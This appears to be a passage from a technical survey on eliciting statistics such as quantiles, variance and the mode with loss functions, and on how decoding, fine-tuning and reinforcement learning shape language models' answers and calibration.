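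For positive outcomes, one loss in their family is easy to check. Let q be the reported α-quantile and t the reported average of the worst 1 − α of cases, and define

K(q, y) = q + max(y − q, 0)/(1 − α).

This is pinball loss divided by 1 − α, plus the outcome y, so its expected value is lowest when q is the α-quantile. That lowest value is the true tail average, T. Now take the loss

L(q, t, y) = K(q, y)/t + ln t.

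The model's best q is the quantile, whatever t it reports. With that q, the expected loss is T/t + ln t. Its slope is (t − T)/t², so the loss is lowest at t = T. In the repair example with α = ½, the best report is a median of two weeks and an average of seven weeks for the worst half of cases.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that both pairs work because one summary minimizes an expected loss and the other is the minimum value. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, and the variance is that minimum. The quantile minimizes the expected value of a different loss, and the tail average is that minimum. However, a loss for either pair can compare only joint reports, so it can't rank two banks that publish tail averages without the matching quantiles.

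In *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, Frongillo and Kash (2015) propose asking how many numbers someone must elicit to compute a statistic, rather than whether the statistic is elicitable. They call this number the statistic's elicitation complexity. The variance has a complexity of two. A statistic with a complexity of one may still not be elicitable. For example, the square of the mean has a complexity of one because it can be computed by eliciting the mean and squaring it. But it fails the mixture test, because beliefs with means of −2 and 2 both give 4, while their even mixture gives 0.

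### Asking a model how unsure it is

Suppose a developer wants a model to score its uncertainty about each repair-time estimate from 0 (certain) to 100 (no idea), and plans to train that score on how long the repairs took. No loss that depends only on the score and the actual repair time can make an accurate score the best report for every belief the model might have. The same is true if the developer asks for a standard deviation or an error bar instead.

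The developer can ask for quantities that are elicitable and compute the spread from them. The 10% and 90% quantiles are a practical choice, each trained with its own pinball loss. Their difference is not elicitable, but the pair is, because the sum of the two losses is lowest when each report minimizes its own loss. Fissler and Ziegel also proved that, under some smoothness conditions, every loss that elicits several quantiles is a sum of this kind. The developer can instead fix an answer and ask for the probability that it is correct. Correctness is a yes-or-no event, so any strictly proper scoring rule elicits that probability. A later section covers models that choose both the answer and the confidence.

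The single score fails because one outcome contains no information about spread, whereas two outcomes can. If two repairs are independent and the model has the same belief about both, half the squared difference between their durations has an expected value equal to the variance, so squared error on that quantity elicits the variance. Independence matters because if both cars need the same part and the model's main doubt is whether the part is in stock, the repairs will either both be short or both be long, and their difference will be small even when the model is very unsure.

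### The mode

Whether a loss can elicit the mode depends on whether the possible outcomes are discrete or continuous. For discrete outcomes, zero-one loss elicits it. According to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021), zero-one loss is essentially the only loss that does, whereas the mean and the median can each be elicited by a large family of losses. For continuous outcomes, the mode is the highest point of the probability density. Every exact value has probability zero, so the expected zero-one loss is 1 for every report.

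The mode passes the mixture test, because if two densities are both highest at t, any mixture of them is too. The test therefore doesn't rule out that some other loss would work. Gneiting left the question open, and in 2014 Claudio Heinrich proved that no loss elicits the mode if the belief can have any density. This was the first example of a statistic that passes the test but isn't elicitable. Under mild conditions, passing is enough for statistics that vary continuously with the belief. The mode doesn't, because when a density has two peaks of almost equal height, a tiny change in the belief can move the mode from one to the other.

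Heinrich's proof relied on densities with a tall, thin spike that contains almost no probability. Outcomes rarely fall in the spike, so no loss can reward reporting it by much. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler concede that the proof has doubtful relevance for applied work, where it is usually reasonable to assume that a density is continuous or has a single peak. They then proved that the mode is not elicitable even if every density is continuous and has only one peak.

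Their proof uses densities that are nearly uniform on an interval containing two points, x₁ and x₂. If the density has a slight peak at x₁, a loss that elicits the mode must have a lower expected value for reporting x₁ than for reporting x₂. If the peak is at x₂ instead, the order reverses. As both densities flatten towards the uniform distribution, both requirements can hold only if L(x₁, y) and L(x₂, y) have the same average over the interval. This is true for every interval that contains both points. Comparing intervals of different lengths shows that L(x₁, y) and L(x₂, y) are equal for almost every outcome y outside the stretch between x₁ and x₂, and a further step covers the outcomes inside it. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the report, so it can't elicit the mode or any other summary.

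The mode is elicitable for narrower classes of belief. If every density is symmetric with a single peak, the mean, median and mode coincide, so a loss that elicits the mean also elicits the mode. The almost flat densities in the proof have off-centre peaks, so they fall outside this class.

Asking for more numbers doesn't rescue the mode as it rescued the variance. Dearborn and Frongillo (2019), in *On the indirect elicitability of the mode and modal interval*, proved that nobody can compute it from any finite number of elicitable quantities of the usual kind. By the usual kind they mean quantities that satisfy a condition from the last section, that some expression averages zero exactly when the report is correct. Means, quantiles and expectiles all do. (Without a restriction of this sort the question is trivial, because a single real number can encode a whole distribution in its digits.)

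Suppose someone claims to compute the mode from k such quantities. Dearborn and Frongillo build a density from separate bumps of similar height, with one bump slightly taller than the others and more than k other bumps. Holding each quantity fixed gives a linear equation in the heights of the bumps. Since there are more heights than equations, some heights can change without changing any of the k quantities. A large enough change makes a different bump the tallest, which moves the mode, so the k quantities cannot determine it. A similar argument works for mixtures of normal distributions. Dearborn and Frongillo left open whether the result extends to densities with a single peak.

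### Answers within a tolerance

On a continuous scale, a common substitute for zero-one loss counts a report as correct if it is within some tolerance c of the outcome. This loss elicits the centre of the most probable window of width 2c. In the repair example, the mode is one week, but with a tolerance of one week the best report is two weeks, since the window from one to three weeks has a probability of 70%. With a tolerance of half a week, the best report is 1.5 weeks, since the window from one to two weeks has a probability of 60%, even though the model gives 1.5 weeks itself a probability of zero.

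The centre of the window approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, but on a finite sample, even a very small tolerance can give a report far from the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo, following an earlier experiment of Heinrich's, tested this on a mixture of two normal distributions. One had a weight of 75%, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The other had a weight of 25%, a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mode is at −1.99, where the density is about 3% higher than at the second peak near 2. They drew 10,000 values, found the report with the lowest average tolerance loss on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. For tolerances between 0.001 and 0.1, the report was nearer to the true mode than to the other peak in 424 to 447 of the 1,000 trials.

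Two peaks of such similar height are a hard case for the method. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best window around the mode should catch about 408 of the 10,000 values and the best window around the other peak about 399, but each count varies by around 20 by chance. The second peak is also broader, so more windows near it could have the highest count by chance. A smaller tolerance catches fewer values and makes the chance variation relatively larger. With a tolerance of 0.5, the report was never nearer to the mode than to the other peak. This is correct for that loss, because the window around 2 has a probability of 19.6% and the one around −2 only 17.7%.

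The distinction between discrete and continuous answers also matters for an argument in Friedl and colleagues' paper on honest models. They count a model's most probable answer as its honest one, and they cite Heinrich as having shown that no rule elicits the mode. Heinrich's theorem is about continuous densities, while their formal definitions cover discrete variables, so the theorem does not rule out a reward that favours honest answers in their setting. For a discrete variable, a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one makes the most probable answer the best. The paper uses this fact in one of its examples, where a football referee who receives a reward for every correct offside call does best by always making the call that is most likely to be right.

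Language models also give discrete answers, since there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. A reward for exact matches therefore elicits the mode even when the question is about a continuous quantity, but which mode depends on the rounding. If a model's belief is the mixture of two normal distributions above, the most probable answer is 2 when the question asks for a whole number and −2.0 when it asks for one decimal place.

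## Next-word training and the choice of how to read out an answer

A language model learns its probabilities for texts such as "2" and "−2.0" in training. For each token of a training text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token and incurs log loss on the one that actually follows. Engineers usually call this loss cross-entropy. If the model gives "ten" a probability of 30% and then "weeks" 90%, it gives "ten weeks" 27%, and its two losses add up to −ln 0.3 − ln 0.9 = −ln 0.27. In general, for a prompt x and a continuation y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

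−Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = −ln p(y | x).

Training on one token at a time therefore amounts to log loss on the whole continuation. Log loss is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest only when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it follows that prompt in the source of the training data. Next-word training thus pushes the model to report a full distribution rather than a single answer. This holds for numbers too, although the loss treats digits as unrelated symbols. Song and Bahri (2025) found in *Decoding-Based Regression* that models trained this way on numbers written as text can capture smooth numerical distributions.

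The distribution describes text, however, and text can be inaccurate. Suppose garages tend to promise quick repairs, and 70% of web pages about a certain fault give the repair time as "one week", although only 20% of these repairs finish that soon. After a prompt that resembles those pages, the prediction with the lowest log loss gives "one week" a probability of 70%, even if the model could work out the 20% from its other training. (A later section covers the false statements that can result.) If the training text records the actual outcomes, as in workshop logs that end with the duration of the repair, the best distribution over the next words is also the best distribution over durations.

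### Choosing one answer from the distribution

A user normally sees one answer, so some procedure has to pick it from the distribution. This procedure, called decoding, determines which statistic the user gets.

The simplest procedure is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. In the repair example, a model that samples answers "1" 40% of the time. The distribution can be estimated from many samples, but a single sample is a poor report. Its expected squared error is 30.58, twice that of the mean, because the sample and the outcome each add the belief's variance. It is exactly right 30% of the time, compared with 40% for the mode.

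Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which gives the mode if the answer is a single token. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 this is plain sampling, and as T approaches zero it becomes greedy decoding. If each answer in the repair example is one token, temperature has the following effect.

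| Temperature | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | Mean of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 13% | 3% | 30% | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 5% | 0.3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

With longer answers, greedy decoding can miss the mode. Suppose a model starts its answer with "a" (55%) or "ten" (45%). After "a" it continues with "week" (40%), "fortnight" (30%) or "month" (30%), and after "ten" with "weeks" (80%) or "days" (20%). Greedy decoding produces "a week", which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.4 = 22%, but the most likely full answer is "ten weeks", at 0.45 × 0.8 = 36%. Lowering the temperature also shifts sampling toward "a week". At T = 0.25, the model writes "a week" 42% of the time and "ten weeks" only 31%.

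A better search for the mode doesn't always give a better answer. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites a finding by Stahlberg and Byrne that the most likely output of a translation model was often an empty text. Long texts have low probabilities because each extra word multiplies the text's probability by a number below one. If each word in a 20-word translation has a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of 1.2%, so an empty translation with a probability of 2% would be more likely.

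Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the decoding was at fault rather than the models. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. Sampled translations were about as long as human ones and mostly used words and word orders at similar rates. Beam search, which looks for the most likely text by keeping several partial texts at once, usually gave shorter translations that resembled the training data less. The models also spread probability over a great many translations. For sentences like those in the training data, 1,000 samples covered on average 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the languages.

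Even for short answers, the mode can mislead when one answer has several wordings. In an example from Lukasik and colleagues, a model asked for the hottest month of the year gives "May" a probability of 28%, "July" 25%, "Month of July" 24% and "July 2023" 23%. "May" is the most likely text, but the three wordings of July total 72%.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Instead of looking for the most likely text, a developer can choose a loss and look for the answer with the lowest expected loss under the model's own distribution. "Bayes risk" is another name for expected loss, so researchers call this minimum Bayes risk decoding. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, trace it to a 2002 proposal for machine translation. Nobody can compute the expected loss of every possible text, so practical versions rely on samples:

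1. Sample N answers from the model.
2. For each sampled answer, compute its average loss when each of the N samples in turn plays the role of the true answer.
3. Output the answer with the lowest average loss.

Suppose ten samples in the repair example are four "1"s, two "2"s, one "3" and three "10"s. With absolute error, the method outputs 2, the median. With squared error, it outputs 3, the sample closest to the mean of 4.1. With zero-one loss, it outputs 1, the most frequent answer. Majority voting over sampled solutions, a common technique for arithmetic problems, is therefore minimum Bayes risk decoding with this loss.

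The method also solves the hottest-month problem if the loss gives credit for partial matches. F1, a common score for short answers, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. "July" has an expected F1 of 0.52 and "May" has 0.28, because "July" gets partial credit against both longer wordings.

The choice of loss comes after training, so one model can give the mean to one user and the median to another. But the result is only as good as the model's distribution. Daheim and colleagues point out that a single trained network can approximate the true distribution poorly, especially when training data are scarce, so they pool samples from several versions of the network that all fit the data. They also use the expected loss to decide when a model should abstain.

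### Means and medians of sampled answers

Numerical answers require no search, because the mean of the samples is the best report under squared error and the median is the best under absolute error. Gruver and colleagues used medians of sampled forecasts for time series in 2023, and Lukasik and colleagues later generalized the idea into a method called regression-aware inference. In their product-review example, described earlier, the most likely rating, five stars, has an expected absolute error of 1.8 stars, compared with 1.4 for the median, three stars.

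They tested the method on three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model, with 1,500 examples from each of two datasets. In one, the model estimated how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5, scored by root mean squared error. In the other, it predicted the star rating of an Amazon review, scored by mean absolute error. They drew 16 samples per question and weighted them to imitate a temperature of 0.25.

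| Task and model size | Error with greedy decoding | Error with the mean or median of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 |
| Sentence similarity, middle | 0.685 | 0.649 |
| Sentence similarity, largest | 0.628 | 0.610 |
| Star ratings, smallest | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Star ratings, middle | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Star ratings, largest | 0.294 | 0.291 |

Lukasik and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as models grow. This is clearest for the star ratings, where the gain fell from 0.021 stars for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. The entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, fell from 1.06 to 0.36. When nearly all samples agree, the mode and the median are usually the same.

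For sentence similarity, the entropy fell only from 1.14 to 0.98. Much of the shrinkage in the benefit of averaging seems to come from the low temperature, which pulls the mean towards the mode. With plain samples at a temperature of 1, the largest model's error was 0.580 instead of 0.610. When the researchers tuned the temperature on separate examples, averaging reduced the error by 6% to 8% at every model size. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how uncertain the model remains about the task rather than on model size itself.

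A few samples give most of the gain. On sentence similarity, two samples beat greedy decoding, and more than eight added little. Another option is to compute the model's probability for each value on a fixed grid, but the grid can miss the most likely values. If a model puts most of its probability very close to 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly, a grid from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 gives an average of 2.5.

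### Training a model to output the mean

Averaging can fail if the distribution is slightly wrong, because log loss doesn't depend on how far misplaced probability is from the truth. Suppose the true rating is one star. A model that puts 90% on one star and 10% on two stars has the same log loss as one that puts 90% on one star and 10% on five stars. But their means are 1.1 and 1.4, so their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, proved that this problem grows with the range of the answers. For answers up to 100, a distribution can have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.01 from the truth and a mean that is off by 2.5.

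Their remedy, RAFT, is to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) with squared error on the mean of its output distribution:

(y* − Σ p(y | x) y)²,

where y* is the correct value and the sum runs over a grid such as the digits 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2 models on 10,000 Amazon reviews from each of three product categories, and also on the sentence-similarity task. For music reviews, the model with 2 billion parameters had these root mean squared errors:

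| Training | Greedy decoding | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Fine-tuning on log loss | 1.16 | 0.88 |
| RAFT | – | 0.50 |

Another approach adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal activity directly into a number. When trained on squared error, it scored 0.52, so most of the improvement came from matching the training loss to the metric rather than from using token probabilities. Averaging after log-loss fine-tuning was also less reliable than the theory suggests. In one of the eight combinations of dataset and model size, it raised the error from 0.78 to 0.86.

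After training on RAFT's loss alone, a model's output probabilities may not be a reliable measure of its uncertainty. The loss depends only on the mean, so a model that gives three stars 80% and four stars 20% has the same loss as one that gives one star 45% and five stars 55%, since both means are 3.2. Adding ordinary log loss on the correct answer solves this in theory. The true distribution minimizes both losses and is the only one that minimizes log loss, so the sum is strictly proper.

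*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) compared these approaches on newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using six datasets of human ratings for sentence similarity, translations and computer code. Without fine-tuning, averaging samples made little difference: the average correlation with the human ratings was 0.550 for decoded answers and 0.560 for means of samples. After fine-tuning on log loss, the gap was wider, with 0.572 for decoded answers and 0.618 for means. RAFT reached 0.661. Su and Lease's own method, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network on its internal activity, reached 0.729, although RAFT did better with fewer than 256 training examples. They used Huber loss, but their method also beat RAFT when they trained it on squared error. *SPR-RAFT* extends RAFT to biomedical quantities such as the length of a clinical trial.

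### Judges that average their ratings

Developers often use one language model to rate the answers of another. The judge usually outputs its most likely rating, but a developer with access to the token probabilities can use them to compute the average rating instead. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how often each method agreed with people about which of two answers was better. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, several ways of prompting them and two benchmarks. When OpenAI's GPT-4o rated single answers from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 84.0% with the most likely rating to 88.0% with the average. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta, it rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

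Most of this gain comes from breaking ties, which count as half a correct answer. GPT-4o's top ratings tied in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the average favoured the better answer 72% of the time. Breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points, nearly all of the 4.0 gained. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. When Wang and colleagues rounded the average to a whole number, GPT-4o's accuracy fell back to 85.2%.

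Accuracy on pairs elicits the answer more likely to be the better one, rather than the average rating. Wang and colleagues also tried a rule closer to this, which picks the answer more likely to have the higher rating. It gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 87.8%, about the same as using the average rating.

Written reasoning reduced the benefit of averaging. When GPT-4o explained its judgment before rating, the standard deviation of its ratings fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's accuracy with the average fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. After a judge writes an argument for a rating, its probabilities reflect that argument, and a different argument might have led to a different rating. Some of its uncertainty therefore shows up only when it writes its reasoning several times.

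Training can make reasoning and averaging work together. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained judges on log loss for the reasoning and the score, plus squared error for the mean score. They first used reasoning written by GPT-4. On the training questions, the resulting judge's error was 0.12 when it read GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 when it wrote its own. They therefore had this judge write reasoning for every training example, paired that reasoning with the correct scores, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs. The new judge's error was 0.45 with either the reasoning it was trained on or its own.

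On four test sets, the final judge, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores. A version trained on the same reasoning with log loss alone reached a correlation of 0.521 when it output a decoded score and 0.617 when it output the mean. Most of the improvement came from changing the readout of an already trained model, and squared-error training added the rest.

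These studies measure correlation, which depends on a whole set of ratings, rather than a loss on individual answers. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that the mean is still the right report, because it maximizes the expected correlation measure as well as minimizing squared error. For an untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.436 for the decoded rating and 0.437 for the mean.

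Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several lines of reasoning and is trained to favour those that earn a higher reward. They started from a TRACT judge with a correlation of 0.632. A reward for exactly correct ratings raised the correlation to 0.641, and a reward based on the squared error of the mean rating, plus a log-loss term, raised it to 0.679. Squared error on the most probable rating alone gave only 0.634. With that reward, if the correct rating is five, a line of reasoning that leads the judge to give five a probability of 80% earns the same reward as one that leads it to 90%, because five is the most probable rating in both cases. A reward based on the mean can favour the line of reasoning that leaves less probability on low ratings.

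## Reward for correct answers

Reinforcement learning changes the model's distribution, whereas the previous section's methods mostly read an answer out of a distribution that has already been trained. The most common version for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each response and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

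Suppose a model thinks three answers to a question have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% of being correct. Write p(y) for these beliefs and π(y) for the probability that the model outputs answer y when it samples. The expected reward is

Σ π(y) p(y).

Suppose a model assigns three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is linear in the output probabilities, so moving one percentage point of output from the second answer to the first raises it by 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.002, no matter how much has already moved. Sampling in proportion to belief gives an expected reward of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, while always giving the top answer gives 0.50. Training therefore pushes the model to report the mode every time, as zero-one loss does.

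Each question has only one correct answer, and a model that practises on the same question for long enough can simply learn it. The percentages make sense as frequencies over questions that the model cannot tell apart, where the first answer is right for half of them. (The calculation also assumes that the checker never errs and that the model gets no credit for abstaining, which later sections take up.)

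### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, partly to keep its text coherent. If π₀ is the starting distribution and β the weight of the penalty, training maximizes

Σ π(y) p(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that maximizing reward without the penalty collapses the distribution. With the penalty, the best distribution is

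π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(p(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, take logarithms of this formula, solve for p(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π\*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is a divergence from π\*, which is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum.

If the starting model's output matches its beliefs and β is 0.1, the three products π₀(y) exp(p(y)/β) are 74.2, 6.0 and 1.5. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 91%, 7% and 2%. Other values of β give the following results.

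| Penalty weight β | First answer | Second | Third | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 56% | 27% | 17% | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 69% | 21% | 10% | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

In practice the weight is often much smaller. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At that weight, if two answers start out equally likely and their expected rewards differ by 0.1, the better one ends up e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other.

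The reward can help when the starting model's output doesn't match its beliefs. In the last section's example, web pages gave "one week" for 70% of repairs of a certain fault, although only 20% finished that soon. Suppose the starting model repeats the 70% and answers "longer" the other 30% of the time, but could work out from its information that "longer" is right 80% of the time. The two answers become equally likely at β = (0.8 − 0.2)/ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.71. At any lower β the model favours "longer", the answer that is more often true, and at β = 0.1 it gives that answer 99% of the time.

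Either way, the output frequencies no longer match the model's belief. A user who samples the model a hundred times at β = 0.1 and sees the same answer 91 times might conclude that it is 91% likely to be right, when the model's probability is 50%. Someone who knew the starting distribution and β could in theory reverse the formula, but only if training had reached the exact optimum and they could measure very small probabilities. At β = 0.01, the second answer appears about once in a billion samples.

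### When many responses are correct

A mathematics problem or programming task may have many correct solutions. Every distribution over correct responses earns the full reward of 1, whether it uses one response or many. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that the reward alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a varied model to a repetitive one, or the reverse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that any optimum puts all its probability on a single response, but its linear-programming argument proves only that *some* optimum does.

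In theory, the penalty preserves variety among correct responses. At the optimum, two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, whatever the penalty's weight. Dymetman proved that as the weight shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with all its incorrect responses filtered out.

However, a real network may be unable to represent that filtered model exactly, leaving only imperfect alternatives. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of them correct. One candidate model is correct 93% of the time and gives the correct responses in the same proportions as the starting model. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same response 88% of the time. For penalty weights below about 0.06, the second has the higher objective, because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for repetition.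 Lowering the weight to gain accuracy thus favours a model that repeats itself. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same trade-off, with the penalty preserving diversity but somewhat reducing training accuracy.

### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the base model (trained only to predict the next word) gave options A to D probabilities that closely matched how often options with those probabilities were correct. After further training, the match was much worse. That training included rewards based on human preferences rather than a check for correctness, so the result is consistent with the derivation above but does not test it directly.

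In a closer test, Ma and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, then evaluated it on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, with eight samples per problem. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) over only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This increase was smaller than the rise in confidence, presumably because accuracy improved too. The model was already badly overconfident on these problems before training, and the reward made it worse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also found that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration.

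Most other studies compare base models with the "instruct" versions that developers release, which have usually gone through several kinds of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes this comparison on MMLU for six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and measures confidence in four ways. The table shows the ECE averaged over the six models.

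| Source of the confidence | Base model | Instruct model in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of A, B, C and D | 0.062 | 0.220 |
| Token probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.501 |

Tuning made calibration worse on average by every measure, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Most of the worsening in the token probabilities came from the training itself, since the instruct models still had an average error of 0.193 without the chat format. The errors for stated confidence were high partly because the test was demanding: the models had to rate all four options, three of which are always wrong.

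The chat format matters more when a model rates an answer that appears as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Stated percentages were on average 18 points higher for answers in the model's turn, and ratings in words were 27 points higher. Moving the answer to the user's turn is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

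For open questions, the natural measure of a model's confidence is how often it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, and grouped answers with the same meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but many instruct models were overconfident. In one series of models built on Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss stayed fairly well calibrated, but training on preferences between pairs of answers then made calibration much worse. We would expect this if log loss, which is strictly proper, was keeping the answer frequencies calibrated.

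Reward does not account for all of the poor calibration in reasoning models, because written reasoning also upset calibration without any reward. When base models reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in far fewer than 100% of the samples, so they were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can only be calibrated in this way if it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, which it can't do on a hard problem.

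One large study reached the opposite conclusion about tuning. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and compared base and instruct versions of Qwen3 at several sizes. The instruct versions were better calibrated on token probabilities, stated percentages and hedging words such as "probably", which a second model scored. Qwen3's reasoning mode improved calibration further.

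Differences in measurement probably explain the conflict. The choice of model family cannot, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Qwen3. Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, including some reasoning, so their figure mixes certainty about the answer with certainty about the wording. They also asked every model for its answer and confidence in a fixed format, which suits models trained to follow instructions. The probabilities of the answer options are better evidence of whether output probabilities still show the belief, and they became less reliable after tuning. Tao and colleagues' results still show that a tuned model can be better than its base model at stating its confidence when asked.

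### Fewer different answers

If training concentrates probability on the top answer, repeated attempts should become less useful. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used several mathematics benchmarks to compare base models with versions trained on correctness rewards. The trained versions did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

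*What Broke & Why* (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls this "decisive" evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. That is too strong, because on a test of 30 problems this drop would be a single problem. Even a clear crossover would show only that one training run lost coverage, and longer or different training might still teach new skills.

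Models can also learn to concentrate on fewer answers to questions where doing so doesn't help. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the distinct answers that models sampled during training and found fewer than the base model gave, even on questions the models had never answered correctly. The reward can't have favored any answer to those questions, because every answer so far had earned zero. The tendency to repeat one answer must have carried over from questions the models had solved.

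Not every reward reduces the diversity of a model's samples. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) trained models on open-ended writing with a reward for matching the content and style of reference texts. Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between samples from the same model, was 24.0 after training, compared with 23.7 for the instruct model. Many different texts can score well under such a reward.

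### Correcting a tuned model with its base model

If the base model is less accurate but better calibrated, a developer might use it to correct the tuned model's confidence. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows when a developer can do this without knowing any correct answers.

In their example, two models forecast whether investments will double in value. The stronger model gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half a 70% chance, an average of 40%. The weaker model assigns 50% every time, and we know it is calibrated. Half the investments must therefore double, so the stronger model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, raises them to 20% and 80%. This lowers the expected Brier score by exactly 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two groups are, as long as they average 50%. The corrected forecasts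 keep the stronger model's distinction between the groups and take only the overall level from the weaker model.

The general method collects both models' reports on a set of unlabelled questions. It then works out which corrected forecasts are compatible with the weaker model being calibrated, and picks the ones closest to the stronger model's original forecasts. Kong and colleagues proved that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when no pattern of outcomes could make both models calibrated. The method can't detect an overconfident model's errors if they are consistent with everything the base model reports.

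The main assumption is that the weaker model is calibrated. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by subtracting a term that grows with the weaker model's calibration error, and the guarantee still holds if the correction gains more than this term. A small labelled sample can help check whether the base model is the better calibrated of the two.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three 8-billion-parameter models, using each model's base version to correct the confidence of its instruct version. Each report was an answer with a confidence taken from the token probabilities.

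| Model and benchmark | ECE of base model | ECE of instruct model | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
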